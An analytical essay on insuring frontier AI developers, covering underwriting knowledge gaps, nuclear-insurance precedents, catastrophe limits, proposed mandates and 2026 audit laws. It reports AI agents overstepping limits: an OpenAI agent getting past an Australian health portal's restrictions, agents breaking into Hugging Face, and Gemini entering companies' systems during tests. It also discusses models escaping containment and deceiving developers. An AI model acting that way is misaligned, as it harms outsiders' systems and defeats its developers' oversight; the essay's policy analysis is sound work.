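Insurers take a greater legal risk when they agree to refuse customers than when they agree on policy terms. In 1988 several states sued insurers and reinsurers, alleging that they had conspired to force changes to the standard general liability policy. The Supreme Court decided in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993) that insurers do not commit a boycott merely by agreeing on the terms they will accept for a policy, but may commit one if they refuse unrelated business to force others to accept those terms. Reinsurers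 could probably agree not to reinsure AI policies that lack a payment cap, but they could not safely threaten to withdraw an insurer's fire reinsurance until it added the cap to its AI policies.

The European Union let its special exemption for insurers expire in 2017, so insurers have to justify such agreements there under the ordinary competition rules. An open standard that each insurer is free to use or ignore is the easiest to defend, but also the easiest for insurers to abandon when customers are scarce.

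## What insurers can know about frontier AI

Even an insurer with no competitors would have to know which safety conditions to ask for. It can work them out for the hotel chain's refund agent by testing the agent. But a frontier developer's risks also depend on how it trains its models and what those models do before release. According to Trout, almost everyone with the relevant expertise works in the AI industry.

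### What the developer sees and the underwriter doesn't

Insurers have only recently begun to use much AI. The Lloyd's Market Association's *AI adoption more than doubles across the Lloyd's market in 12 months* (2026) reports on 39 firms that hold more than 60 per cent of the market's capacity. About half of firms had little or no AI in 2025. Insurers can cover technology they don't use, so this is weak evidence of ignorance, but it suggests that many underwriters had little everyday experience of the systems they were insuring.

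An underwriter can test a frontier developer's released model as any customer would and read its model card. The developer's staff can also see the training data, the logs of every test, results left out of the model card, and unreleased models. An outsider may not know which of these to ask for.

The models also change quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. If that continued through a twelve-month policy, a developer whose best model could do one-hour tasks at the start would have one that could do eight-hour tasks by renewal. They add that agents' reliability has improved more slowly than their capabilities, so mistakes may become more expensive.

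Much of the evidence for this trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An insurer that hired the best evaluators available would therefore get its least reliable figures for the most capable models.

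### Two surveys about AI governance

Trout and colleagues argue that underwriters are too relaxed about AI. They cite the contrast, mentioned earlier, between what Lloyd's underwriters think of their policyholders' AI risk management and what businesses report about their own.

The full results of the Lloyd's survey suggest even more confidence among underwriters than the "nearly half" figure that Trout and colleagues cite. The Lloyd's Market Association found that 45 per cent of responses rated policyholders' risk management adequate "in most cases", 37 per cent rated it adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and only 18 per cent rated it inadequate.

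However, most answers rested on opinion because, as the association admits, insurers collect little data about how their policyholders use AI. The samples were also small. Members could choose from 65 scenarios, and none of the four in the published analysis drew more than 19 responses. On the scenario about faulty professional advice, 89 per cent of respondents approved of policyholders' risk management, which probably means 17 people out of 19. Yet a third did not know whether policyholders tested their AI adequately, so at least a few must have approved of the risk management without knowing this.

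Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025 and found that 21 per cent had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte chose organisations "on the leading edge of AI", which may not resemble the customers of Lloyd's insurers. The 21 per cent figure also covers only agents, while the Lloyd's survey defined AI broadly enough to include self-driving cars.

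Both results could be accurate. Suppose that of an insurer's 100 policyholders, 50 use only simple AI tools and manage them well, 20 use agents and have mature governance, and 30 use agents without it. An underwriter could truthfully say that risk management is adequate in most cases, because it is adequate at 70 companies. Deloitte's question would still produce a figure of 20 per cent.

To show that underwriters are overconfident, researchers would have to ask underwriters and policyholders about the same companies and check who was right. The association's admission that insurers collect little data is better evidence of a gap than the comparison between the surveys.

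### What developers found out late

Developers don't always know what their own models have done. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past the restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics. The government's systems did not detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

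OpenAI discovered its agent's access to a Medicare portal in mid-August, when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company has said it wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner.

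Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during tests in May. Google was at least the fourth major developer to admit a similar failure in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*. One careless team can't fully explain failures at four companies.

If OpenAI had applied for insurance on 1 July and been asked on the form whether its models had ever entered an outsider's systems without permission, an honest answer would have left out the Australian portal. Depending on the law and the wording, the insurer might later have been able to rescind the policy over the mistake, but it still would not have known about the risk in July.

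More technical knowledge would have helped the underwriter only if it had led someone to search OpenAI's logs. The company evidently had records of the June activity, since it found the activity by reviewing old runs, but no one there noticed it for about two months. Without knowing how to train a model, an insurer could ask a developer how long such reviews take and require it to do them sooner.

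### How nuclear insurers managed with few accidents

Insurers have previously priced a dangerous new technology with very little claims data. After Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, American insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), to sell liability cover to nuclear power plants. ANI employed engineers who inspected the plants, built their own models of the risk and recommended improvements. It uses the inspections to set each site's Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium.

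Trout cites research that found these ratings correlated with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. The institute usually keeps its index private, so ANI's engineers probably didn't just copy it. The correlations are good evidence that the engineers could tell better-run plants from worse ones, at least as other experts judged them. Accidents have been too rare to show whether any of these experts could predict one.

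Trout also cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer the risk insurers seemed to be assuming. The result was about one accident serious enough to damage a reactor's core for every 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 report for the US government had estimated one in 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years and the government's implies one every 200 years. A 1992 review based on actual events at plants found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

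The insurers' estimate is impressive given how few accidents they had to study, but there are reasons for caution. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, after the government's report and before the study of premiums, so the insurers may have known something that the government's experts could not. Insurers also charge extra when they are uncertain, so a high premium can look like a good forecast when accidents turn out to be more common than officials expected. American plants have since run for several thousand reactor-years without another accident of that kind. At the insurers' rate of one in 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten, so either the plants became much safer or the insurers were too pessimistic.

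AI insurers would find it harder to do what ANI's engineers do. In a short essay comparing the two industries, aashishreddy points out that reactor designs were fairly stable, that physics limited the ways they could fail, and that earlier incidents helped insurers check their risk models. A nuclear plant would still have the same reactor a year after an inspection, but a frontier developer might have replaced its best model twice. There is also no long record of serious AI accidents to check forecasts against.

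### Dangers that insurers overlook

Trout looks at cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have thought of it, even if they can't measure it precisely. They do badly when they haven't considered it.

Life insurers coped fairly well with the COVID-19 pandemic. They already planned for epidemics, using historical data and models of how disease spreads. Insurers that covered business interruption fared worse. They had not expected long lockdowns, and some believed that their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them.

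Trout suggests that such failures reflect the limits of what anyone could have known, since governments and businesses were surprised too. That seems too generous to the business insurers. They could not have predicted the lockdowns in detail, but life insurers had been modelling pandemics for years, and the business insurers could have asked them what a bad one might do.

AI insurers could make the same mistake if they learn about AI only from claims in their own line of business. Trout recommends that any law requiring frontier developers to buy insurance also require their insurers to search systematically for new threats, perhaps with the government. An inexpensive first step would be to ask safety researchers every few months which failures have appeared in tests but not yet among customers.

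### Ways to close the gap

An insurer could hire its own evaluators. Ten evaluators at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million, more than half of the $9 million premium in the earlier example of a developer with $300 million of cover. If the same team examined three developers that each paid this premium, it would cost less than a fifth of their combined premiums. Frontier developers are few enough that one small team could know them all, which is a reason for insurers to share a team, as nuclear insurers share ANI's engineers.

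Trout's proposed mutual could also borrow engineers from the developers that own it, as happens in the nuclear industry. These engineers would know where to look for problems. But they would be inspecting a rival's unreleased work before returning to their own employer, so developers would probably restrict what the engineers could see. Engineers might also be reluctant to criticise a practice their own company followed.

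Specialist MGAs already employ people who can test AI systems, but they mostly test products built on AI models. Someone who can trick a customer service AI into giving a refund may not know how to check whether an unreleased model can escape its test environment. The insurers that put up the capital would also have to judge whether the MGA's testers are competent, and they may have nobody on staff who can.

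Better data would help with the more frequent failures. Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether AI is becoming riskier by comparing an incident index with a usage index. The incident index combines lawsuits with reports of misuse and near misses. The usage index combines the number of users, the amount of text that models process and customers' spending. Use grew substantially faster than incidents.

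They have only three annual figures, and they acknowledge that companies tend to hide AI failures to protect their reputations. Even if the result is right, insurers' claims could rise. If use grows tenfold and incidents fivefold, each use is half as risky, but an insurer that bases premiums on revenue could face five times as many claims from customers whose revenue and premiums have not changed.

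Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database that combines public reports with policyholders' private ones, using standard categories. They also suggest that NIST run a voluntary, anonymous database like the one NASA runs for pilots to report near misses. To set prices from either database, insurers would also need to know how many tasks went well, which they could learn only from customers' or model providers' usage data.

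They also recommend a law requiring companies to disclose severe AI incidents, like the US rules that require listed companies to report serious cyberattacks. In the Australian case, a duty to report promptly after discovery could have shortened the delay by at most about four weeks, from mid-August to 10 September. It would not have shortened the previous eight weeks, when OpenAI did not know about the incident. A law or an insurer could address that earlier delay by setting a deadline for reviewing test logs.

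### Judging the developer instead of the model

An underwriter may be able to check whether a frontier AI developer is careless without understanding its model. aashishreddy thinks insurers could assess a developer's internal governance, monitoring and safeguards, much as nuclear regulators license the company that operates a plant.

| Question for the developer | Evidence that an underwriter could check | What would need a specialist |
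|---|---|---|
| How soon does someone review the logs of a test? | Dates of tests and reviews | Whether the reviewers would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour |
| Can a model under test reach outside systems? | Network settings, and a security firm's attempt to get out | Whether a more capable model could find a route that the firm missed |
| Who can stop a training run? | Records of runs that staff stopped, and why | Whether they should have stopped others |
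| Whom does the developer tell after an incident? | Dates of past incidents and notices | How dangerous each incident was |

An insurer that asked the first two questions in early 2026 might have found weaknesses behind several of that year's incidents. It could then have made cover conditional on a weekly review of test logs, a requirement that would remain useful when the next model arrived.

A developer can describe good management without practicing it, though. Insurers of company directors have asked about company culture for decades, but researchers found that they did little to improve it. A developer could also review its logs every week and still miss the important entry. The insurer would therefore need at least a few people who know the field well enough to challenge a confident answer and notice when its questions are outdated.

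That may be enough expertise to set sensible conditions, but not to price catastrophe coverage. Even an insurer that hired the developers' best engineers would lack a reliable estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, because the developers don't seem to have one either.

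## Risks too large for insurers to price or pay for

The AI policies on sale in 2026 cover the kind of trouble the hotel chain's refund agent might cause, such as a wrong answer, a leaked booking or a payment to the wrong person. Safety researchers worry more about AI that helps someone build a mass-casualty weapon, shuts down a power grid or escapes its developer's control. Trout and colleagues treat these dangers separately in their plan for insuring AI agents, and say covering them will take institutions built for the purpose.

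Ordinary business policies exclude most of these risks. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error, even if it leads to many lawsuits. If one breach exposes the data of 100,000 customers and they file 50 lawsuits, a company with a $5 million limit per claim gets at most $5 million in total.

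### A $50 million limit on a $100 billion harm

Suppose a frontier developer's model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's insurance pays at most $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $50,000. A precaution that halved the chance would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but the insurer's expected payout by only $25,000, which is less than the cost of employing one inspector.

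The developer has more at stake than its insurer, but it can't lose more than it owns. The table assumes that a court would hold the developer liable for the whole harm.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected loss per year | Saving if the chance halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million |
| Developer with $10 billion of assets | $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
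| Insurer with a $50 million limit | $50 million | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Insurer with a $2 billion limit | $2 billion | $2 million | $1 million |
| Several insurers with $20 billion of limits | $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |

If the precaution were a programme of tests for dangerous capabilities that cost $8 million a year, society would gain $42 million from it. But the developer would save only $5 million, so it would lose money on the tests, and an insurer with a $2 billion limit could not make up the difference. The insurers with $20 billion at stake could profitably pay for the tests themselves. Trout thinks a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, by combining several policies. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions.

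An insurer may care more about a $2 billion loss than its expected cost suggests, because one such payment could bankrupt it. Trout also points to capital rules, such as the European Union's requirement that an insurer be able to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence. But that is a one-in-200-year standard, and the harm in this example, a one-in-1,000-year event, is too rare on its own for the rule to make an insurer plan for it.

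### Losses that no insurer could carry

An insurer can pay one customer's large claim because most of its other customers don't make one that year. A fault in a widely used AI model could lead many customers to claim at once, and CSIS compares this accumulation risk to terrorism or a pandemic. CSIS also reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk, because they can't estimate the largest possible loss, predict how often losses will occur, or see how customers use the technology.

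Insurers can withdraw cover after a very large loss. They lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, according to Trout. Large building projects and commercial flights stopped, partly because lenders often require that insurance, and the US government had to step in. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers could withdraw from AI in a similar way, and estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover.

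Some harms would cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay. Trout cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. American property and liability insurers together hold roughly $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay in claims. If AI helped somebody cause a pandemic on that scale, those insurers could pay less than 7 per cent of the cost before running out of money.

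In 2025 Trout judged that a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt many AI start-ups, but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He was unsure about Anthropic, which by June 2026 held more than six times that sum. He concluded that a shortage of assets was not the main problem at the leading companies, because he doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in the bank in case of an accident.

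Insurance also depends on somebody being able to sue. Criminals can't insure themselves against their own attacks, so an insurer would pay for the damage from an AI-assisted weapon only if a court held the developer liable for helping. If a harm has many small causes, victims may not know whom to sue. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody could collect, so a developer's expected liability for human extinction is zero. Trout accepts that insurers can't cover extinction, but hopes that preventing lesser catastrophes would also make it less likely. He has suggested that governments charge developers premiums for uninsurable risks, though for extinction such a premium would be a tax on dangerous activity.

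### Why rare disasters may be where insurers add most

Trout nevertheless thinks insurers could do the most good on catastrophes, because without insurance developers may have less commercial reason to prevent them. If a developer's model invents refund rules, its customers notice and can switch to a rival whose model invents fewer. Developers already spend heavily on this problem, so an insurer has little to add. But if a model escapes during testing and attacks strangers' computers, the developer may lose few sales, because the victims were never its customers.

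Liability should make developers careful not to harm third parties, but it works less well when disasters are rare. Preventing an unlikely disaster doesn't make a product more attractive, so a company competing for customers has a reason to spend the money elsewhere. Rivals can also copy much of its safety research for free. Managers usually stay in a post for a few years and answer for quarterly results, and people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero.

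Even well-meaning developers can cause a disaster if each decides alone whether to release a model. Suppose ten of them each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is about 40 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It gives developers a reason to check one another's judgment, and an insurer they all shared could organise those checks.

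Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive but not conclusive. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 per cent said that safety research should have higher priority. Fewer said it should have "much more" priority when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout also notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. But the survey measures only opinions, and a company can continue such work without a dedicated team.

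The argument also shows only that developers neglect precautions. An insurer with a $50 million limit has almost no reason to make up for that neglect. Trout agrees that the market will not provide the necessary cover by itself, so he proposes a law.

### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Trout would avoid a law that makes many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for harms of every kind but lets insurers write exclusions. Under such a law, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes, sell cover for everyday losses and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest companies would use captives, which are insurers they own.

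His preferred mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, with coverage limits of at least $2 billion. Insurers could not exclude critical infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The law would also ban captive insurance and require a financially strong insurer.

No insurer sells a policy for risks this large. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer limits of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but that insurers probably wouldn't offer much more than $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage AI developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurers provide the cover through a joint underwriting association if the developers don't. He prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members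 and would probably spend more on prevention. Either body would have only a few customers to study and would keep most of the savings from its safety research.

American nuclear power is one proposed model. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An owner must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's policy, and the inspections affect the owner's premium. The institute once got a plant owner's two top executives removed by passing damaging information to the government regulator. Peer pressure evidently worked, but through a regulator that could revoke a licence.

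The owners set all this up only after an accident. Since 1975 the law had required them to share the cost of any very large accident, but only after it happened. Trout notes that they didn't police each other effectively until they had been through a disaster and begun paying premiums in advance, which supports his case for charging AI developers early.

An industry that shares a reputation can also protect it by hiding information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, evidence began to emerge about the owner's practices and the manufacturer's quality control. The two companies settled under pressure from other plant owners. Trout uses the case to show that the owners understood their common interest, but the settlement also limited what the public learned. AI developers who jointly owned an insurer might be just as eager to keep quiet about an escaped model. A mandate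 would therefore need to require the mutual to report incidents to the government.

### Objections to the mandate

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a careful AI developer from a careless one well enough to charge them different premiums. At 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, compared with expected claims of $2 million in the earlier example. The premium would match expected claims only if the insurer expected to pay the full limit once every 10 to 17 years. Most of it would therefore be a charge for uncertainty, and a developer could do little to reduce that charge.

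Trout replies that a government agency would face the same uncertainty, that even crude premiums could slow developers down, and that insurers can require a safeguard without knowing exactly what it is worth. The last point is the most convincing. A $200 million premium is about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it would hardly slow the company down. But if insurance were mandatory, a developer would have to accept its insurer's conditions to operate lawfully.

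Insurers' threat to withhold cover might not be credible. Trout himself says halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". A government that agreed with him would probably step in before an insurer could stop a leading developer from operating.

He also suggests that a legal cap on liability would make premiums more affordable. He expects a high enough cap to have little downside, because companies probably don't become much more careful once the possible damages pass a certain level. If so, the gap between $20 billion of cover and a $100 billion harm matters less than it appears to in the table. This is plausible for a developer that either sum would ruin, but he doesn't say what that level is, and nobody has measured it for AI.

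Insurers with so much at stake might also lobby to reduce developers' liability rather than reduce the danger. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of US liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. That history is less reassuring about a mutual, because its owners would be a few very rich AI companies with their own lobbyists. Trout also accepts that effective private regulation could discourage governments from building their own expertise.

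Public money could cover losses above the mandate's limits. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the one for nuclear power. But developers and insurers have less reason to prevent losses that public money will cover, unless the government charges them according to their risk. The American terrorism programme charges nothing in advance, and Trout cites evidence that it made insurers less careful than similar programmes did in other rich countries. Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would help pay victims, but the investors would not inspect the developer.

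### Whether everyday safeguards also prevent catastrophes

An insurer that cares only about everyday claims might still prevent some catastrophes by accident, because certain safeguards help with both.

| Safeguard | Everyday loss it prevents | Catastrophe it could prevent | Would an insurer with a $50 million limit pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | An agent pays or deletes something it shouldn't | A model reaches outside systems or copies itself | Yes |
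| Logging and review | Faults and fraud continue unnoticed | An escape continues unnoticed | Yes |
| Computer security | Thieves take customers' data | Thieves take the model itself | Yes for the data, less clearly for the model |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Almost none | A developer releases a model that can help to make a weapon | Hardly |
| Work on models' aims | An agent evades a spending limit | A model pursues aims of its own and hides them | Only where it affects claims |

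Whether a safeguard against insurable losses also helps prevent a catastrophe depends on where it is applied. A hotel chain that restricts what its refund agent can access protects its own money but does nothing about an unreleased model in a developer's laboratory. Trout's example of a catastrophe was a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents came close to this when they broke into Hugging Face, though no catastrophe followed. Damage from a break-in like that may be small enough to insure. A policy that covered a developer for harm to outsiders during its tests would give the insurer a reason to pay for stronger containment, which would also help against a more dangerous model.

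Insurers would not see a run of smaller claims that prompted them to test whether a model can help design a pathogen. An insurer that judged models only by their everyday claims might even prefer the more dangerous one, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes for ordinary customers while knowing more about weapons.

Trout expects an insurer under his mandate to pay for capability tests, methods of controlling untrustworthy agents, and possibly research into how models work internally. He doesn't expect it to fund entirely new ways of building AI, because these would be irrelevant to the products it insures. Many of the experts he cites think safe AI will need these new ways of building it.

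## Insurance compared with direct regulation

A government can require tests that no insurer would pay for, because it doesn't have to recover their cost through lower claims. It can send its own inspectors to a frontier developer or license private firms to do the checks. Several American states began to rely on private firms for these checks in 2026, choosing auditors rather than insurers.

### One rule under three arrangements

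Suppose a country wants to stop AI models from breaking into outsiders' computers during testing, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under direct regulation, an agency writes the rule, inspects the developer's test logs, and can fine the developer or halt the tests.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes an alternative in which the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on methods, and the government would hold them to the outcome. American bills call such a body an independent verification organisation (IVO). Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version that protects certified developers from some lawsuits, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into a model law.

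An insurer can make the same rule a condition of cover. Its engineers read the logs, and if the model escapes anyway, the insurer pays the victims' claims against the developer up to the policy's limit.

| | Government regulator | Licensed IVO | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | Legislature or agency | Government sets the outcome, and the IVO chooses the methods | Insurer, in the policy |
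| Who checks | Public inspectors | The IVO that the developer hired | The insurer's engineers, or a firm it hires |
| Who pays if the checker is wrong | Victims, or the developer if they can sue it | The same, though the IVO may lose its licence | The insurer up to its limit, then the developer or the victims |
| Who is covered | Every company the law names | Every company the law names, or only volunteers | Companies that buy a policy |
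| What happens on a breach | A fine or an order to stop | No certificate, and perhaps a report to the government | A higher premium, a refused claim or no renewal |
| To whom the checker answers | Elected officials and courts | The licensing agency, and the client that pays it | Its owners, and officials who check that it can pay claims |

An insurer can lose money when it misjudges a developer, but it has no power over a developer that doesn't buy a policy. Trout doesn't attempt a full comparison with direct regulation. He prefers insurance to newer schemes such as regulatory markets because the industry is mature and regulating it is "more or less a solved problem". Insurers with top ratings failed in the 1980s, which suggests that he is too confident.

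### Weil's case for insurers as verifiers

Weil (2026), a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that IVOs will be too lenient. Developers would usually choose and pay their IVO, so a strict one would lose business to an easier one, as happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke a lenient IVO's licence, but to identify one it would need experts who could check technical judgments, and a government with those experts would have less need for IVOs. Protecting certified developers from lawsuits makes the problem worse, because they then have a reason to do only what earns the certificate.

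Weil would instead require frontier developers to buy liability insurance. The insurer could hire the same specialists that an independent verification organization (IVO) would, or pay an independent firm, and would lose money if the assessment was wrong. It would examine the developer again after a major change, such as a new training run. The government would set a minimum amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay claims.

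But a developer also chooses and pays its insurer. Weil is still right that an insurer has more to lose than an IVO if it overlooks poor safety practice. Suppose an IVO charges $2 million a year, and an insurer charges $9 million for a $300 million limit. The developer neglects the containment of its models, which raises the yearly chance of a claim for the full limit from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. If the IVO overlooks this, it keeps its fee and loses nothing. The insurer's expected claims rise from $3 million to $6 million a year, so it has a good reason to check the containment.

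An insurer with its own capital at stake has a reason to find out about a problem, but not necessarily to insist on a repair. Suppose the insurer finds the problem and the developer threatens to leave rather than fix it. The insurer still expects to keep $3 million of the premium after claims, before its own costs, and would get nothing if the developer left. It could raise the price, but a rival that hasn't noticed the problem would charge less. Even with the higher risk, the rival has an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, so losses might not drive it out of the market for a long time.

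Weil also points to the car insurers' crash-test institute as a model. Insurers fund the institute, but carmakers neither choose nor pay it, and that may explain its independence equally well. Weil doesn't consider it, but a legislature could give IVOs the same independence by assigning them to developers and paying them from a central fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

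The government's job would also be harder than he suggests. To set the minimum cover, officials would have to estimate how much damage a model could do. They would also have to judge whether each insurer has set aside enough to pay claims of a kind nobody has experience of.

Weil accepts that his argument fails for the largest catastrophes. An insurer that couldn't pay for one would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor", so he would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep public oversight of these risks. But a legislature could make IVOs liable for false assessments too. The EU's AI Act already requires most of the private bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance for their own work. An IVO liable for false assessments would have something to lose, though probably less than the insurer with a $300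 million policy.

### What the 2026 measures require

None of the main measures in force or agreed by late 2026 seems to give insurers a formal role.

| Measure | Must developers take part? | Who checks | Who picks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | No | An IVO approved by the state | The developer |
| California's AB 1405 | It regulates auditors, not developers | A registered auditor | The developer |
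| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, above $500 million in yearly revenue | An independent auditor | The developer |
| The EU's AI Act | Yes | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | The Commission |
| White House accord | No | An outside auditor or evaluator | The developer |

California's governor signed both of its laws on 9 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as IVOs. IVOs may charge the companies they assess, but their pay can't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Weil wrote in July that the bill, which then offered a shield from lawsuits, had failed. The legislature passed it in August without the shield and without a proposed AI safety commission that was still in the bill when a California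 State Assembly committee analysed it in July.

From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law must first register with the state, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and the state can remove those who break the rules. Reasonable pay from the audited company is not by itself a conflict of interest.

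In July, Illinois's governor signed a law that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require such audits. The state Senate's version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and requires developers to publish a redacted report within 30 days.

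The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer keeps its own promises. The developer writes its own safety framework and decides which capabilities count as dangerous, so a developer with a lax framework could pass. A bipartisan bill in Congress would have the government make that judgment. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, explains that a federal testing centre, working with other agencies, would set the acceptable level of risk for the most powerful models. The bill appears to be the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs.

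The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models or appoint experts to test them, and order developers to restrict or withdraw their models. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of the $35 billion that Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026 would be about $1 billion, compared with the $3.6 million premium discount in the earlier example of a delayed release.

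The EU's voluntary code of practice also calls for independent assessments in some circumstances, according to Tech Policy Press, which warns that many assessors are small and depend financially on the companies they assess.

In September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

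Read literally, the American state laws could exclude an insurer from officially checking its own policyholders. California bars IVOs from accepting pay that depends on their findings, and the Illinois text bars auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. Either rule could apply to an insurer, because it charges riskier developers more and loses money when they have accidents. Trout's proposed mutual would have a bigger problem, because the developers would own it. Weil wants checkers to have money at stake, whereas these laws try to keep checkers' finances separate from the result. But an auditor that hopes the developer will hire it again next year still has a financial reason to be lenient.

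### Using insurance and regulation together

An insurer could use the official auditor's report. The Illinois auditor has to describe any material departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls in writing, whereas lawyers often tell investigators of cyberattacks not to write their findings down. An underwriter could demand the unredacted report before covering the developer. In California, AB 1405 requires auditors to list gaps in their evidence, so an underwriter could see what still needs testing.

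Incident reports would help insurers less. The Illinois text gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model's attempts to deceive its developer can also count. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified. The state will keep individual reports confidential and give the legislature anonymised totals from 2029. Insurers could use public totals to estimate how often serious incidents happen, but not to decide which developers to charge more.

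Insurers could also give companies a reason to join voluntary schemes. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes mandatory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary verification for harm to people and property, with access to insurance as one of the rewards. CSIS wants governments to license IVOs partly because insurers could then base premiums on verified facts. If insurers lowered premiums for companies certified by a California IVO, more companies would probably apply for certification.

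Private standards can also become part of public rules, as fire insurers' codes did. SB 813 requires the state to consider existing industry standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards where they exist. A standard that insurers had already made common would be an obvious candidate under either bill.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest that governments use insurers' skill at estimating losses. Under the American terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017, and the whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. In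 one modelled attack on nuclear plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

They propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. It could show regulators which failures would be most expensive and show insurers where one failure would affect many policyholders. But participants would estimate the damage from an event they assume has happened, so the exercise wouldn't measure how likely that event was. Somebody would also have to think of the right scenarios.

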